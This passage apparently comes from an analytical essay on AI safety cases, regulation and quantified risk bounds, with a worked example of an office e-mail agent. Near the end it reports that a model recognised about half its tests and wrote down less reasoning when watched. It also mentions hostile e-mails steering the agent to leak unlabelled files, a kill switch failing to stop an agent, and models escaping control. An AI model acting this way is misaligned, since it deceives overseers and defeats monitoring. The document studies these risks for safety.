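- Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run.
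- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

These rules make clear what ends the case, and the dissent report has an author whose job is to find doubts. The vetoes are weaker protection than they may appear, because every senior leader who holds one works for the company that wants the run to succeed.

The guidelines also have a heading for the completeness of residual risk. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the list but worries about relying on a list of risks. He doubts that completing every item would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would help with measurement, because blocked attempts are more common than successful ones and show how often the last safeguard has to work.

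By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

### What frameworks and the law ask

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to comply. Companies that sign it must write their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, judge whether each model meets them and use that judgement to decide whether to proceed. In the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

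That chapter applies to models, not to the systems that other companies build with them. The office agent's developer therefore cannot treat a model provider's compliance as evidence that the agent will keep files confidential. The provider has assessed different harms and knows nothing about the organisation's labels or forwarding rules.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI still bases its management of the most serious risks on an older document, the Preparedness Framework. For each model the newer framework covers, OpenAI documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. It also treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower limit, because better software around the model may reveal more. These requirements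 are sensible, but a reader still cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1 in 100 chance of 50 deaths or only a 1 in 100,000 chance.

Later proposals leave similar gaps. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, describes an OpenAI plan for shared limits at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building anything more capable. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify where the first limit would lie or what would count as passing.

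### A verdict on the office agent

We can judge the office agent's developer by the same six questions. It claimed in writing that the risk of a leak is at most 1 in a million per run, even if outsiders can send the agent any e-mail.

Suppose that the developer has built the monitor that blocks labelled files, with a cap of 20 outgoing messages a day. Sharing a file with an outsider counts as a message. Reviewers have also taken 3,000 messages that the agent sent in ordinary use and traced every file it drew on. They found no confidential file without a label, so the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the share of messages that draw on one. The case then has three supported parts:

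| Claim | Support | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| No file labelled confidential goes outside | Proof about the monitor, and tests of the agent's isolation | A new tool, or a change to the monitor or network |
| At most 1 message in 1,000 draws on a confidential file without a label | 3,000 messages checked, 95% confidence | New kinds of files, new labelling habits, a new AI model or an attack |
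| At most 620 messages go outside in a 31-day month | Proof about the counter that all runs share | A way to send that the counter misses |

Replacing the AI model would invalidate only the second claim, because that claim rests on 3,000 messages showing which files one particular model used. The proofs cover any request a model might make.

In ordinary use, 620 messages with a limit of 0.1% each give at most 0.62 expected leaks a month. By the union bound, the chance of any leak is at most 62%. Averaged over 10,000 runs, the limit on expected leaks is 62 in a million per run, or 62 times the written claim. To support the organisation's target of at most a 1% chance of a leak in a month with the same cap, reviewers would have to check about 186,000 messages without finding an error, which is 25 years of the agent's outgoing mail. Alternatively, if the organisation cut the cap to 10 messages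 a month, the existing evidence would support the 1% limit, but the agent would be much less useful.

The 62% figure does not apply under attack. A hostile e-mail could ask the agent to look for price lists or contracts that staff forgot to label, and the reviewers' sample contains no such messages. Since the written claim allows outsiders to send any e-mail, the evidence gives no useful limit on the probability in that claim. Only the cap still helps, and it would allow all 620 messages to contain confidential material.

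Some risks have no numerical estimate. The agent might reveal a secret through an innocent message, like the lunch invitation, or data might leave by a route that bypasses the monitor. The organisation can only judge how likely such a route is, and even if it is 99% confident that none exists, the remaining 1% uses up its whole monthly risk budget.

The strongest sentence that the developer can defend is:

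*While all outgoing traffic passes through the monitor and its list of outside recipients is correct, no file labelled confidential can go outside, at most 620 messages can go outside in a 31-day month, and in ordinary use like that tested we are 95% confident that at most 1 message in 1,000 draws on a confidential file without a label.*

The developer should list unquantified risks directly after the guarantee. The evidence does not support the claim "We have formally verified that the agent cannot leak confidential files," because the proof covers only attempts to send labelled files out through the monitor.

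The organisation therefore has a meaningful guarantee about labelled files and the volume of mail, but no guarantee that leaks will stay within its limit. If it can tolerate an occasional leak of an ordinary document, it can reasonably use the agent. If a single leaked file could reveal an informant's identity, the organisation should keep such files where the agent cannot open them.

### Whether a number must come first

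For an AI system that might cause a catastrophe, people disagree about whether the developer must have a numerical bound before using it.

Collman and colleagues argue that developers should estimate the total risk they impose on society, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and halt if it exceeds the expected benefits. None of the five company frameworks they reviewed in 2025 stated an acceptable level of residual risk or described how to estimate one. They expect critics to dispute any figures that companies publish, and see this as an advantage because critics have nothing definite to test without a published figure. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would stop.

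Collman and colleagues would accept a guessed number, provided that the developer updates it. A guess can reveal a disagreement, but it is not an upper bound. A stricter rule would require a real upper bound before deployment. If the harm cannot be undone, that bound has to be right the first time, because the developer cannot use early catastrophes to correct it. It also has to cover the whole period in which anyone might run a copy of the model, and include the chance that the developer misunderstands the model. No developer's evidence described here comes close to supporting such a bound, so under the stricter rule a system that could cause irreversible harm could not be deployed yet.

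Others reply that giving a number without good data creates false precision. Suppose that three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 1% and 0.01%. Their ordinary average is 3.7%, while their geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is 0.46%. Reporting only one of these figures would hide the fact that the experts' estimates differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative arguments for assessing risk and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for general-purpose AI. They think formal methods in particular will be hard to apply to such complex models.

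Instead of a fixed number, they suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer keeps reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works well for the office agent, where an extra check might take a few minutes and prevent a minor leak. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction seems infinite. If so, no finite cost would be disproportionate, and the principle would never allow the developer to stop adding safeguards and deploy. Structured judgement about irreversible harm therefore still needs a limit on acceptable risk. Somebody other than the developer should probably set that limit, because the people who would bear the harm have not agreed to the risk.

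Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that structured judgement would stop a dangerous model. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would then have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them for approval, and they could end up approving a dangerous model. Even a perfect test of whether a release was dangerous would not be enough, because someone could steal the model or the methods behind it before release.

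Westover would therefore slow AI development now, without waiting for a better science of risk. He suggests, among other things, that companies should not use a model for AI research until it is six months old. This rule avoids judging each model separately, but it does not establish that a model is safe after six months. He concedes that pausing can be dangerous if it lets an adversary build powerful AI first.

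A third approach is to start small, watch closely and be ready to stop. OpenAI's current process roughly follows this approach. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It then lets employees use a model before the public does, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not meet its standards. The company stopped relying on isolation alone after the Hugging Face attack. Each stage also produces evidence about real use that earlier tests could not provide.

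This approach depends on the monitors. Rodriguez reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If a model recognises half of its tests, the limit that a clean result supports can double. If it also hides its reasoning in use, a month without alerts may only mean that the monitors saw little of that reasoning.

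David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, objects to the company's approach of fixing problems as they emerge because he thinks it guarantees failures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He argues that an irreversible loss of control would be far worse than a nuclear meltdown, and cites an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. OpenAI's stages partly address this objection, because they are meant to reveal problems while a model has limited access, but they do not help if the first serious failure cannot be corrected.

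In his discussion of the cancelled Astra release, Mowshowitz says some incidents may be acceptable if the developer can easily pay for the possible damage and does pay, but he does not extend this to damage without a limit. A developer who relies on careful deployment therefore has to limit the damage beforehand, by means that still work if the model misbehaves and the monitor misses it.

The developer also has to make sure that the harm can be reversed, because withdrawing the product may not undo it. The office agent's developer can switch the agent off in a second but cannot recall a file that a supplier has already read. If every outgoing message were held for two hours, a monitor that raised an alarm within one hour would leave staff time to cancel the message. No such delay is possible once a model has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, so for that harm the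 developer would need evidence before the model first had the chance to escape.
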